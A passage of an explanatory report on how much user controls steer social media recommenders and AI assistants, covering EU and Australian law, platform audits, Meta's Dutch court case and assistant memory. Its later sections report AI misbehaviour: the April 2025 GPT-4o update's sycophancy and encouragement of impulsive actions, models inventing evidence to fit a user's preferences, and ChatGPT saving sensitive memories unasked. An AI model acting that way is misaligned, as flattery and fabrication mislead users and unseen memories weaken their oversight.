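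The theory about watching fits the TikTok audit, in which rejected topics sometimes came back after accounts watched videos about them without pressing the button. But the participants couldn't test their theories. The study also included only people who had kept using the button. Someone who pressed it twice, saw no change and gave up would not have qualified, so we can't tell from the interviews why most people rarely press it.

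### Settings that do nothing

When people can't tell what a control does, having one may be enough to make them feel better about their feed. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with Twitter feeds in *The illusion of control* (2018). Some participants had a slider that was supposed to change how popular the posts in their feed were. The slider worked for some of them and produced a random selection of posts for others.

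People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The fake one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. With either slider, people often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match the setting. The researchers also asked about the controls people already used on social media. Using them had little effect on satisfaction, and people often used their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

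A larger study, co-authored by Vaccaro, found a much weaker effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 762 people who each browsed a feed of tweets for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, and some had a slider that only shuffled the posts. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and even that was between the group with the working slider and the group with a randomly ordered feed and no setting.

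Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it, which would have lowered the average effect. But even if those people accounted for the whole 0.13-point gain, they would have gained only about 0.4 points each (0.13 / 0.3), less than half the effect found in 2018. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users browsing their own feeds also found small effects, although more than 60% of those with a slider used it.

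The 2018 result may have been partly due to the design of the feed, which showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, so even the fake slider was useful. In the newer study, people could see more posts by scrolling.

Research outside social media also suggests that choice gives people a false sense of control less often than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Letting people choose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made them feel more likely to get a good result. When it did, this was because some people already believed that the options differed.

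A control that does nothing is therefore less likely to increase satisfaction greatly than the 2018 experiment suggested. However, nobody has tested this with a button that people use over several months, and a fake control can still affect how much control people feel they have. In the 2025 study, using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. If a platform reports that users feel more in control after it adds a setting, it would still need to compare that setting with a fake one to show how much of the improvement comes from what the setting does.

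People can feel powerless even when a control works. In a Mozilla survey of 2,757 people, many felt that YouTube's controls don't change recommendations at all. Mozilla's own experiment showed that they do, though often not by much. With an 11% reduction, someone who would have seen nine unwanted videos sees eight, which is easy to miss. The respondents had volunteered for a Mozilla project called RegretsReporter, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most YouTube users. In the Michigan survey, which recruited people differently, every button except "Dislike" got an average rating above the midpoint of the scale.

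### Two explanations for low use

Perhaps most people don't use the controls because they are content with what they are shown. Another Social Media Today column argues that people expect an app to work out their interests from their activity and will switch apps if it can't. The column offers no data, but someone who likes their feed has little reason to open a settings menu.

In the Michigan survey, 226 of the 274 respondents had received recommendations they didn't want, which suggests that most people would have at least some use for the buttons. This doesn't mean they were unhappy with YouTube overall, since a person can dislike an occasional video and still not think it worth the two clicks to use a button.

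The alternative explanation is that the controls are hard to find and unrewarding. Among people who knew about the "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" button and had come across unwanted videos, more than 80% had used it, and most people on the Facebook tour changed a setting once they had seen it. But people who already know about a button may have gone looking for it, so telling everyone else about it might not lead to the same rate of use.

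Mozilla's visibility test avoids this problem because Mozilla assigned the extra button at random, so people with and without it should have been about equally content with YouTube on average. Those with the button still gave about twice as much feedback, so contentment can't fully explain how rarely people use YouTube's own buttons, at least among volunteers like these.

Some people may also have given up on the controls, or never thought them worth trying. In 2018, Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reported that notable shares of American users felt ordinary people had little control over their feeds and had not tried to influence them. These users would look the same as contented ones in a platform's usage figures.

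Instagram has been trying to make its controls easier to reach. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported on prototypes that open Your Algorithm when someone pulls down the feed or swipes up on a Reel, and that add feedback buttons to individual Reels. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, warned that some might not work out. If they launch and people keep using them, that would suggest the old controls were too hard to find. If use rises and then falls, people may have fixed what bothered them or decided that the controls don't work. Instagram would have to ask them which it was, or check whether their feeds had changed.

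## Legal duties to offer controls, and how compliance is checked

Platforms chose to offer most of the controls described so far, and could withdraw them, but the law has begun to require a few. In the EU, the largest platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and a Dutch court has ordered Meta to stop undoing people's choice to use it. Australia passed a law in November 2026 that lets the government require a choice of default feed. However, the EU's rules on recommender controls don't specify how much pressing "Not interested" must change recommendations, and the first official audits of YouTube, Meta and TikTok didn't measure how much any control changes them.

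### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act mainly requires disclosure. As DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains, platforms must describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time through an easily accessible function.

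Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer any options. Article 38 does, but only for very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, so an app with a main feed and a separate video feed needs such an option for each feed.

The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Roughly, profiling means using personal data automatically to work out something about a person, such as their interests. Article 38 doesn't require the non-profiled feed to be useful to the reader.

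According to the law firm Freshfields, the disclosure duty requires platforms to explain the relative importance of their parameters, but not to list every parameter or reveal how they weight each one. A company can therefore say that watch history counts for more than likes without publishing a table of weights like X's.

Neither article requires a "Not interested" button or sets a minimum effect for one. As far as these two articles are concerned, a button that removes 11% of unwanted videos is as lawful as one that removes 88%. (A button that did nothing at all might break Article 25, which bans deceptive design.)

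### What the official auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* compares four reports from the first round of the Act's annual outside audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another accounting firm, KPMG, audited TikTok. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options, but gave no figure for the difference.

In nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that users could select and change their preferred option at any time, and that the function was "directly and easily accessible". An auditor could reach those conclusions by finding the setting in the app, without looking at any recommended posts.

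In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam disagreed with EY's earlier finding on the setting, ruling that the non-profiled option was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of the same two apps. Meta may have changed the apps after EY's audit, so EY wasn't necessarily wrong. But the Act doesn't say how many taps "easily accessible" allows, so each auditor has to decide.

KPMG was more cautious about TikTok. It said it could not determine whether choosing an option had "appropriately altered" the recommender throughout the audit period, because it lacked the evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to the system. The options may still have worked all year.

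TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted gaps in the evidence, while other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar gaps. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so if an auditor's candour leads to a worse result, they have a reason to prefer a firm that asks fewer questions.

The audit method is part of the problem. The auditors followed a general assurance standard rooted in financial auditing, which has them inspect documents, interview staff, watch a procedure or repeat it themselves. This works well for something like a company's rules for approving payments, which will probably work tomorrow if they work today. But a recommender keeps learning from new data, and its engineers keep changing it, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how it behaves during the rest of the year.

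Auditors can't safely rely on what an app tells its users. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites an earlier study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed them.

The study covers only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Later rounds may also have improved.

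### A test of what the option does

*Beyond the Checkbox* recommends adding tests with sock puppets that run for days or weeks, for example to see whether selecting the non-profiled option changes anything. A change wouldn't be enough to show compliance with Article 38, because a feed could look completely different after the switch and still depend on a profile of the user. A better test would check whether what the account watched before the switch can still be inferred from the feed.

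Suppose an auditor creates 20 accounts with the same age, country, language and followed accounts, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it spends a week watching cooking videos or fitness videos. All 20 then switch to the non-profiled option and stop watching anything. Someone who doesn't know the histories looks at each feed and guesses which kind of video the account had watched.

If the feed ignores viewing history, each guess has a 50% chance of being right. The probability of getting 15 or more right out of 20 is then about 2%, so a score that high would be good evidence that the platform was still using the history. The guesser should first run the same test on the personalised feeds, to confirm that the difference is visible when it exists. A score near 10 would suggest that the platform was ignoring the history, but with only 20 accounts the test could miss a weak influence.

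An automated version could run every week, which would address KPMG's difficulty. If an update in March broke the option, the March results would show it, even if TikTok had not told the auditors about the update.

A longer version of the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues could measure how much a "Not interested" button reduces unwanted content and how long the reduction lasts. Regulators would still have to decide what reduction is large enough.

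*Beyond the Checkbox* describes the drawbacks of audits that use sock puppets (scripted accounts). Researchers have to build separate software for each platform, the accounts don't behave much like people, and the results are often hard to reproduce. These audits also can't examine a company's security practices or governance, so conventional audits would still be needed for those.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

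Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch national election, because Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or changed section. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that the group also objected to the non-profiled feed's interface, which looked quite different and lacked essential functions. The group saw this as a penalty for choosing that feed.

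On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta and ordered it to keep people's choice of the non-profiled feed when they close the app or move around in it. The court reasoned that because people have to actively select that feed, moving to another section can't count as a decision to give it up. Making them choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue". Meta also had to make the option as easy to find as the control for sorting comments, where users can switch directly between "For you" and "Latest".

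Meta argued that the orders should apply only until the election and that it would need six to twelve months to carry them out. If the court had accepted both arguments, the orders would have expired before Meta carried them out.

An appeal court gave Meta until 31 December to make the changes. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of its Dutch users didn't get them until at least mid-March, a delay the company attributed to bugs. Just before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the substance of the ruling, and it argued mainly that the case had not been urgent. On 10 March the court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

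Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. As of July 2026, the court had not ruled. The changes apply only in the Netherlands, and a win could allow Meta to bring back the version it uses in the rest of the EU.

This kind of control was relatively easy for a court to judge, because anyone can check whether an app has kept a setting by closing and reopening it. If Bits of Freedom had complained that "Not interested" was too weak, the judges would have needed something like the Michigan audit, and a standard to compare the result with.

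### What the Commission has done

The European Commission is the main enforcer of the Act for very large platforms. Meta argued that the Dutch dispute was a matter for the Commission and other European regulators, not national courts. But according to Fabbri, the Commission has not issued guidance on how platforms should meet Article 27(3), which covers switching between options. Fabbri thinks the Commission may prefer to wait and see how platforms respond when told they aren't complying. Prescribing a design would invite technical objections from the companies.

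In July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta on addictive design. One charge was that Meta had not properly considered how features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage people to keep scrolling. That charge concerns how Meta assesses risks, not whether its controls work.

The Commission may not yet know enough to go further. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on how people interact with recommenders, including how often they switch to a feed not based on profiling or give explicit feedback, although platforms already have those figures.

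Outside complaints may force a decision on whether platforms comply. In March 2026, EDRi (2026) complained that YouTube makes its non-profiled option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The complaint relies on the same three articles as the Dutch case.

### Australia's choice of default

Australia's Digital Duty of Care law, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, could reach further than the EU's articles on recommender controls, but how far depends on rules the government hasn't made yet.

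Australia's prime minister and communications minister announced the government's plan in September in *My feed, My Way* (Albanese and Wells). Social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users over 16 could choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one that shows only the friends and creators they follow. Platforms would have to respect that choice when people open the app, the same requirement Bits of Freedom had to go to court for.

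The September draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), doesn't spell out this choice. It lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which allow people to manage how features such as recommendations work for them. The House of Representatives then amended the bill, but it still included the tools and the minister's powers over them when a Senate committee examined it in November.

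The vote therefore didn't itself give Australians a new feed control. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care, which would end in about November 2027. The feed choice also depends on the minister's rules, and the government has been consulting on them.

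A note in the draft goes further than the government's announcement, which covers only the default feed. It says the minister may specify a tool by "the amount or kind of control" it gives users. On a plain reading, a minister could, for example, require a "Not interested" button to reduce similar videos by at least half in a standard test, though the government has not announced a plan to do this.

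The Australian choice also differs from the European one. GeekRadar points out that a following-only feed determines whose posts appear but not their order. Unless the rules say otherwise, a platform could keep ranking those posts by predicted engagement, using the same profile as before, which wouldn't count as non-profiled in the EU. A list of the most popular posts in the country would satisfy Article 38 but wouldn't be a following-only feed.

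The rules will need careful definitions. Under the September draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with the user's account. Taken literally, that includes the list of accounts the user follows, so even a service that only shows their posts in chronological order would have one.

A court sets the penalty for breaching the duty, up to A$109.2 million or 5% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Under the September draft, failing to provide a required tool would count as a breach.

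In Australia, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists "sock puppet identities" under research and data access. This suggests that the law may give some researchers a legal basis for audits with automated accounts, which could make testing easier.

### The campaign in Britain

Teach Us Consent, the group whose campaign preceded the Australian plan, now wants Britain to make recommendation algorithms opt-in. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that its supporters include former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand. In a poll the group commissioned of 1,966 British adults, 90% said they were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. This is strong evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that these adults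 want to switch off their own recommendations.

The British government replied that it was bringing in a social media ban for under-16s, which doesn't address the campaign's request on behalf of adults.

Big platforms gave Channel 4 News two arguments in defence of their algorithms. One company said its automated system removes more than 90% of hate speech, self-harm material and graphic violence before anyone sees or reports it. This is a weak argument against an opt-in, because a platform can keep removing such posts whatever feed people choose. Another company said its recommendations reduce borderline content and favour authoritative sources on news and health. This argument is better, because a following-only feed could lose that effect, as the 2020 Facebook experiment suggests.

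Britain already comes closer to requiring "Not interested" buttons for children. The children's codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, have been in effect since July 2025 and recommend that large services with enough risk of harmful content let children give negative feedback on recommended posts. If the ban goes ahead, this recommendation will matter mostly to 16- and 17-year-olds on the platforms the ban covers.

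### Should the law make platforms offer a choice?

One argument for requiring controls by law is that platforms won't offer them on their own. TikTok had no plans to offer its non-profiled feed outside the EU, and Meta kept undoing its users' choice until an Amsterdam court intervened. The court argued that people in a democracy need to be free to choose how they get information, especially before an election.

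A lasting choice of feed also takes much less effort than "Not interested" does. People make it once, instead of rejecting one video after another, and can easily see whether the app has kept it.

The main objection is that most people will keep the platform's default setting. According to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out*, the Australian government avoided calling its plan either opt-in or opt-out and said the tools would provide both. The plan's effect will depend on what happens to people who ignore the notification. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 choose the following-only feed, 30 choose recommendations and 50 dismiss the message. If dismissing it leaves recommendations on, 80 people have them, compared with 30 if it leaves them off.

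Some politicians want the law to require that recommender algorithms be off by default. The Australian Greens called for platforms to get explicit consent before showing people algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes an Irish bill that goes further. It would ban recommender algorithms on video-sharing platforms for anyone under 18 or of unknown age, and ban profiling-based ones for adults who haven't opted in.

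An opt-in would protect people who never open a settings menu, but it would also take recommendations away from many who like them and never said so. Those people could turn recommendations back on fairly easily, while people who dislike them have often had to search for the setting that turns them off. That is a reasonable argument for an opt-in, provided the feed people get instead isn't worse for them.

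Turning recommendations off may make the feed worse for some people, because someone who follows only a few accounts could open the app to an almost empty page. One expert quoted by Scimex (2026) pointed out that an all-or-nothing choice also suits few people perfectly, since some want a limited amount of recommended content among posts from accounts they follow. The same expert noted that the draft law leaves room for such finer controls. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, regards an off switch as a sensible start but would rather see governments encourage open alternatives, in which someone other than the company running the network can rank the posts.

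Another objection is that offering a choice shifts the burden onto users. If a platform keeps recommending posts about illness to someone with health anxiety, it shouldn't be able to answer that she could have changed her feed. The EU and Australia partly avoid this by also requiring platforms to deal with the risks of their own designs. These duties protect people who keep the personalised feed, which a setting can't do. In Australia, they are also more controversial than the choice of feed. The opposition argued that the penalties could push platforms to restrict lawful speech. That worry hardly applies to choosing a feed, which removes nothing from the platform.

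Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they are given. Meta could answer that for the Netherlands. In January 2026 it gave most of its Dutch users an easier, lasting way to choose a non-profiled feed, while about 4% kept the old interface for at least two more months. If Meta chose that 4% at random, it could measure the effect of the court's order by comparing the share of each group that used the non-profiled feed.

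## What the findings suggest about steering AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write answers instead of ranking posts, but they too let people adjust what they get. A written instruction to an assistant probably has a larger and more visible effect than pressing "Not interested", but that effect can weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT also draws on information that users never asked it to keep. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work differently, because a company can use them to train the assistant that everybody uses.

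### Where the controls act

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three assistants can keep information from past conversations. ChatGPT was the first to do so and is the most widely used. ChatGPT's main controls act in different places.

| ChatGPT control | What the user does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Writes standing guidance | The text the model reads in new conversations |
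| Personality and characteristics | Chooses a style, or more or less warmth | The style of ChatGPT's replies |
| Memory | Reads, corrects or deletes stored information | The text the model reads when a memory seems relevant |
| Thumbs up or down | Rates an answer | Tests of new models, and sometimes their training |

Assistants run on language models, which write each answer from text called the context, including the conversation so far and usually some instructions from the company. Custom instructions and relevant memories generally go into the context too, so the model can read a request in the user's own words. Adding them doesn't change the model itself. A recommender, by contrast, has to turn a "Not interested" press into predictions about other posts.

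OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that custom instructions apply to new conversations. Someone who edits an instruction during a chat and sees no difference could wrongly conclude that the instruction doesn't work, as could an X user who refreshes the feed too soon after pressing a button.

The personality setting affects how ChatGPT talks to the user, but OpenAI says it doesn't control everything the user asks ChatGPT to write, such as emails or code. In December 2025, OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "will try to follow" these settings, so it may not always follow them.

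Memory has changed the most. ChatGPT originally kept a list of separate facts, many saved during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, which the company began introducing in June 2026, that combines information from many conversations in the background. Users can read a summary of the result, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

A rating might not change the rater's own assistant. The company can use ratings, like Facebook's survey answers, to train its system on what people like on average. A person who gives a thumbs-down to a long answer may therefore get another long answer the next day, unless they also ask for shorter ones.

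### Following a preference many turns later

A model may not apply an instruction even after reading it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* with PrefEval, a set of 1,000 preferences and matching questions. In one example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose questions whose ordinary answers would probably go against the preference, and put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

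Another language model judged whether each answer respected the preference and was still helpful. When ten turns of conversation separated the preference from the question, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers also tested adding a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences. The table shows the results for three of the stronger models on questions about restaurants for travellers.

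| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so a model that improved must have been able to find the preference in the conversation but had earlier failed to apply it. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Claude or Gemini, which suggests that they couldn't find the preference.

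PrefEval's questions were deliberately difficult, and the preference was a remark in an ordinary conversation, so these figures don't mean that assistants ignored 93% of what people told them. A custom instruction should be easier to apply, at least early on, because it enters every new conversation, but this is an inference, since PrefEval didn't test custom instructions. The models it tested are also far behind those of late 2026.

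Newer models have the same weakness to some degree. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,300 preferences belonging to 100 invented users. Scores were lower in longer conversations and when users implied a preference instead of stating it. Moving the relevant remarks further from the final question also lowered scores, even when total length stayed the same. A simple reminder again helped.

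GPT-5's scores fell more steeply than most, but this doesn't make it the worst model. It followed preferences better than the others at the start, so its scores had further to fall. The scoring also rewarded answers for mentioning the user's preference, and some people might find those mentions irritating. A vegetarian, for example, may want a list of restaurants without being told each time that the assistant remembers their diet.

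### Side effects of personalisation

An assistant can follow a preference and make the answer worse in another way. For *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) collected three months of real conversations from two people who used an AI reading tool for their work. They found 66 cases in which an earlier remark, such as a request for a particular kind of analysis, should also have affected a later task. They then gave three models the later task, with or without the earlier conversation or a summary of the preference.

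A score of 2 meant the preference had properly changed the answer, and 0 meant it was absent from the answer. The average was about 0.63 without any history, 0.84 with the full conversation and 0.87 with a summary that the model was told to apply. The models fell short of fully following the preferences even when the context contained the right information.

Fabricated evidence also became more common, appearing in 5.8% of answers without history, 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the summary. In Yang and Liu's examples, the model supplied the kind of specific evidence the person liked, but nothing in the material for the new task supported it. The judge couldn't see the earlier conversation, so some of the details it counted as fabricated may have come from there. GPT-4o showed no such increase, and two users are too few to show how common the problem is. Still, a person who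 asks for more evidence is worse off if the model invents it.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* offers a way to measure this kind of problem. The 2025 study separates miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, from side effects, which are changes the user didn't request. Suppose someone asks for a text to be 4 points easier to read but no shorter. The model makes it 3 points easier and, on a similar scale, 2 points shorter. The miscalibration is 1, the side effect is 2, and the total distance from the request is

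√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2

Side effects were common even in strong models. Further training on this task made the models easier to steer but did not remove the side effects. A recommender has a similar side effect when a keyword filter hides a mushroom recipe because the recipe mentions steak.

### Guessing what was never said

Assistants can also infer preferences from behaviour, as recommenders do. In *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this, using 28 to 44 days of daily logs from each of 42 people on matters such as meals, work, exercise and shopping. The 54 models tested tried to predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

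With no information about the person, the models were right 34.8% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The full log raised the average to 47.2%. The best model reached 55.0% with the log alone. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 73.2%, but only when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers.

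About half of the events in the logs were synthetic. The researchers added them to fill gaps and to express some of the survey preferences through behaviour. Removing these events lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points for the four models they checked, so the real logs contained useful information, but less than the main results suggest.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour matters much more than a written profile, since adding the profile to the behaviour log raised accuracy by only 3.5 points. This comparison is unfair to the profile because the models received the log first. If both revealed that someone was vegetarian, any resulting gain in accuracy was attributed to the log. A test with the profile alone would show how much people can achieve by describing themselves.

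Whichever comparison is right, a model that gets nearly half of these questions wrong shouldn't treat its guesses about a user as facts. An assistant could ask the user when it is unsure, which is harder for a feed that has to choose the next video immediately.

### What ChatGPT stores without a request

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT kept about people under its earlier memory system. They obtained conversation histories from 80 users who had requested their data under EU law. The histories contained 2,050 memories for 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found them in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had apparently saved the other 96% on its own.

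A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), had almost the same result. It examined 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found no request for 95.36% of them. Both searches could have missed requests in unusual wording, but that is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

An assistant isn't necessarily failing when it saves a memory without being asked. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may do this with useful details, and many people would rather not repeat themselves. But people can't review a memory they don't know about, and when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it didn't always show a notification when it saved one. They also found memories that presented a passing symptom as a lasting condition.

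In the study by Dash and colleagues, about 28% of memories contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a person's fears or goals. About 7% contained especially sensitive data, most often about health, although OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories. It agreed with two researchers 74% of the time on average on a sample they also labelled for personal data.

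Most of the memories (84%) were based directly on what the user had said. The 65 people had about 32 memories each, so at that rate about five per person were not directly based on the user's words. Some of those five may be reasonable inferences, but a wrong memory can affect later answers without the user knowing why.

### Seeing and deleting a memory

ChatGPT's memory summary gives users a readable account of what the system has inferred, which few recommenders offer. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave out details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that influenced the answer.

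Button labels can also mislead. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but deletes nothing. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they shared it, and any other copies, such as files. They may also have to disconnect an app that contains it. Deleting only the chat can leave the memory in place.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found that the visible memory showed only part of what the systems had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced the personal information researchers could recover but did not always eliminate it.

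One reason may be that a fact can influence other memories before the user deletes it. For example, someone mentions a gambling problem, and the assistant also notes that they prefer holidays away from casinos. Deleting the first memory leaves the second. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested deletion in an experimental memory system by comparing the edited memory with one that had never contained the exchange. The edited version revealed fewer deleted answers than a model told to forget, but a specially designed test could still distinguish it from the memory that had never contained the exchange. Similarly, switching off X's algorithm doesn't remove the accounts that people followed because of it.

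### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

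OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring these and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

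A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.9 to 0.5. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87

With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10. This can happen if people give slightly better ratings to answers that agree with them, even if nobody wants a flattering assistant.

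The ratings were also part of the reason OpenAI missed the problem. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model and got good results from their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A test based on users' immediate reactions is poorly suited to catching this problem, because the model has learned to give answers that users like right away.

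Ratings are explicit signals, but they don't necessarily show what is good for a person over months. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

It's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. But the episode shows that an individual has little control over training based on everyone's feedback. A user who gave every flattering answer a thumbs-down would have been one of about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

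People could still try to counteract the flattery with instructions. About 8% of the discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were about prompts or settings for doing this. Some people are therefore looking for a remedy, but this percentage doesn't measure how well the prompts or settings worked.

### Are assistants easier to steer than feeds?

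Users can probably change an assistant's answers more than they can change a recommender's suggestions. Someone who asks for an answer in Spanish can expect the whole answer to change immediately, whereas a viewer may have to reject many videos to clear a subject from YouTube's homepage. No study has measured both kinds of control on the same scale, so this is an inference from how the systems work. The difference is largest for simple requests about language, length or format. The response to a request for honest criticism depends much more on how the company trained the model.

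Users can also express scope better with instructions. The person who is tired of car crashes could tell an assistant to avoid them but keep discussing motor racing. Written feed requests allow similar detail, but a recommender has to find matching posts, while an assistant can write a suitable answer. The side effects Yang and Liu found are a reason for caution, since an assistant can follow the exact wording of a request and still give a poor answer.

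It is less clear that steering lasts longer in an assistant than in a feed. A feed can drift back toward content a user rejected if the user watches it again. An assistant can follow an instruction less closely just because a lot of text has come after it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models drifted noticeably from their instructions within about eight turns. Newer models may do better, and starting a new chat restores the custom instructions without the old conversation.

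An assistant's memory could produce something closer to the relapse seen on TikTok. Suppose the person who is giving up betting tells an assistant never to suggest it, then one bad evening asks for the odds on a match. A memory that updates itself from recent chats might record a renewed interest in betting. OpenAI's system is supposed to both follow preferences and stay current, and here those aims conflict. There appears to be no published test of which takes priority. A custom instruction would be safer than a remark in a chat, because users write it themselves and can check that it is still there.

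The clearest advantage of assistants over recommender systems is that users can more easily check what their settings change. A user can ask ChatGPT a question, then ask it again in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", which leaves out memories and custom instructions. Someone scrolling a feed never gets to make this comparison. Answers also vary by chance, so asking several times makes the comparison more reliable.

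This check is limited because both chats use the same underlying model and so share any tendency that comes from training. In April 2025, a user comparing the two could have found them equally flattering and learned nothing about the cause. A company chooses an assistant's training for all users, just as it chooses a recommender's goals.

### When a chat steers a feed

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram in most regions. Someone who chats with Meta's assistant about hiking, for example, might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

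A user's request to the assistant is only an implicit signal to the recommender, even though it is written in full sentences, because the user was asking for help rather than for a different feed. Someone who asks how to stop gambling has in one sense shown an interest in the subject, but more posts about betting would serve them badly. Meta says the change should also help it show less of what people don't want, but doesn't explain how it would interpret such a question.

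Meta's announcement doesn't mention a setting that stops the company from using people's AI chats for personalisation. It points people to their ad preferences and feed controls, which change what they see but don't stop Meta from using the chats. People can also keep Meta from using their AI chats on WhatsApp to personalise their other accounts by leaving WhatsApp unlinked from those accounts in Meta's Accounts Center. Avoiding the assistant altogether would prevent new chats from being used, but that is a lot to give up for control over a feed.

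Meta also says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics and certain other sensitive topics to show people ads. The promise mentions only ads, but the woman in Panoptykon's study was distressed by suggested posts. If she had asked Meta's assistant about a symptom, the promise might not have protected her from similar posts.

### Testing the controls on assistants

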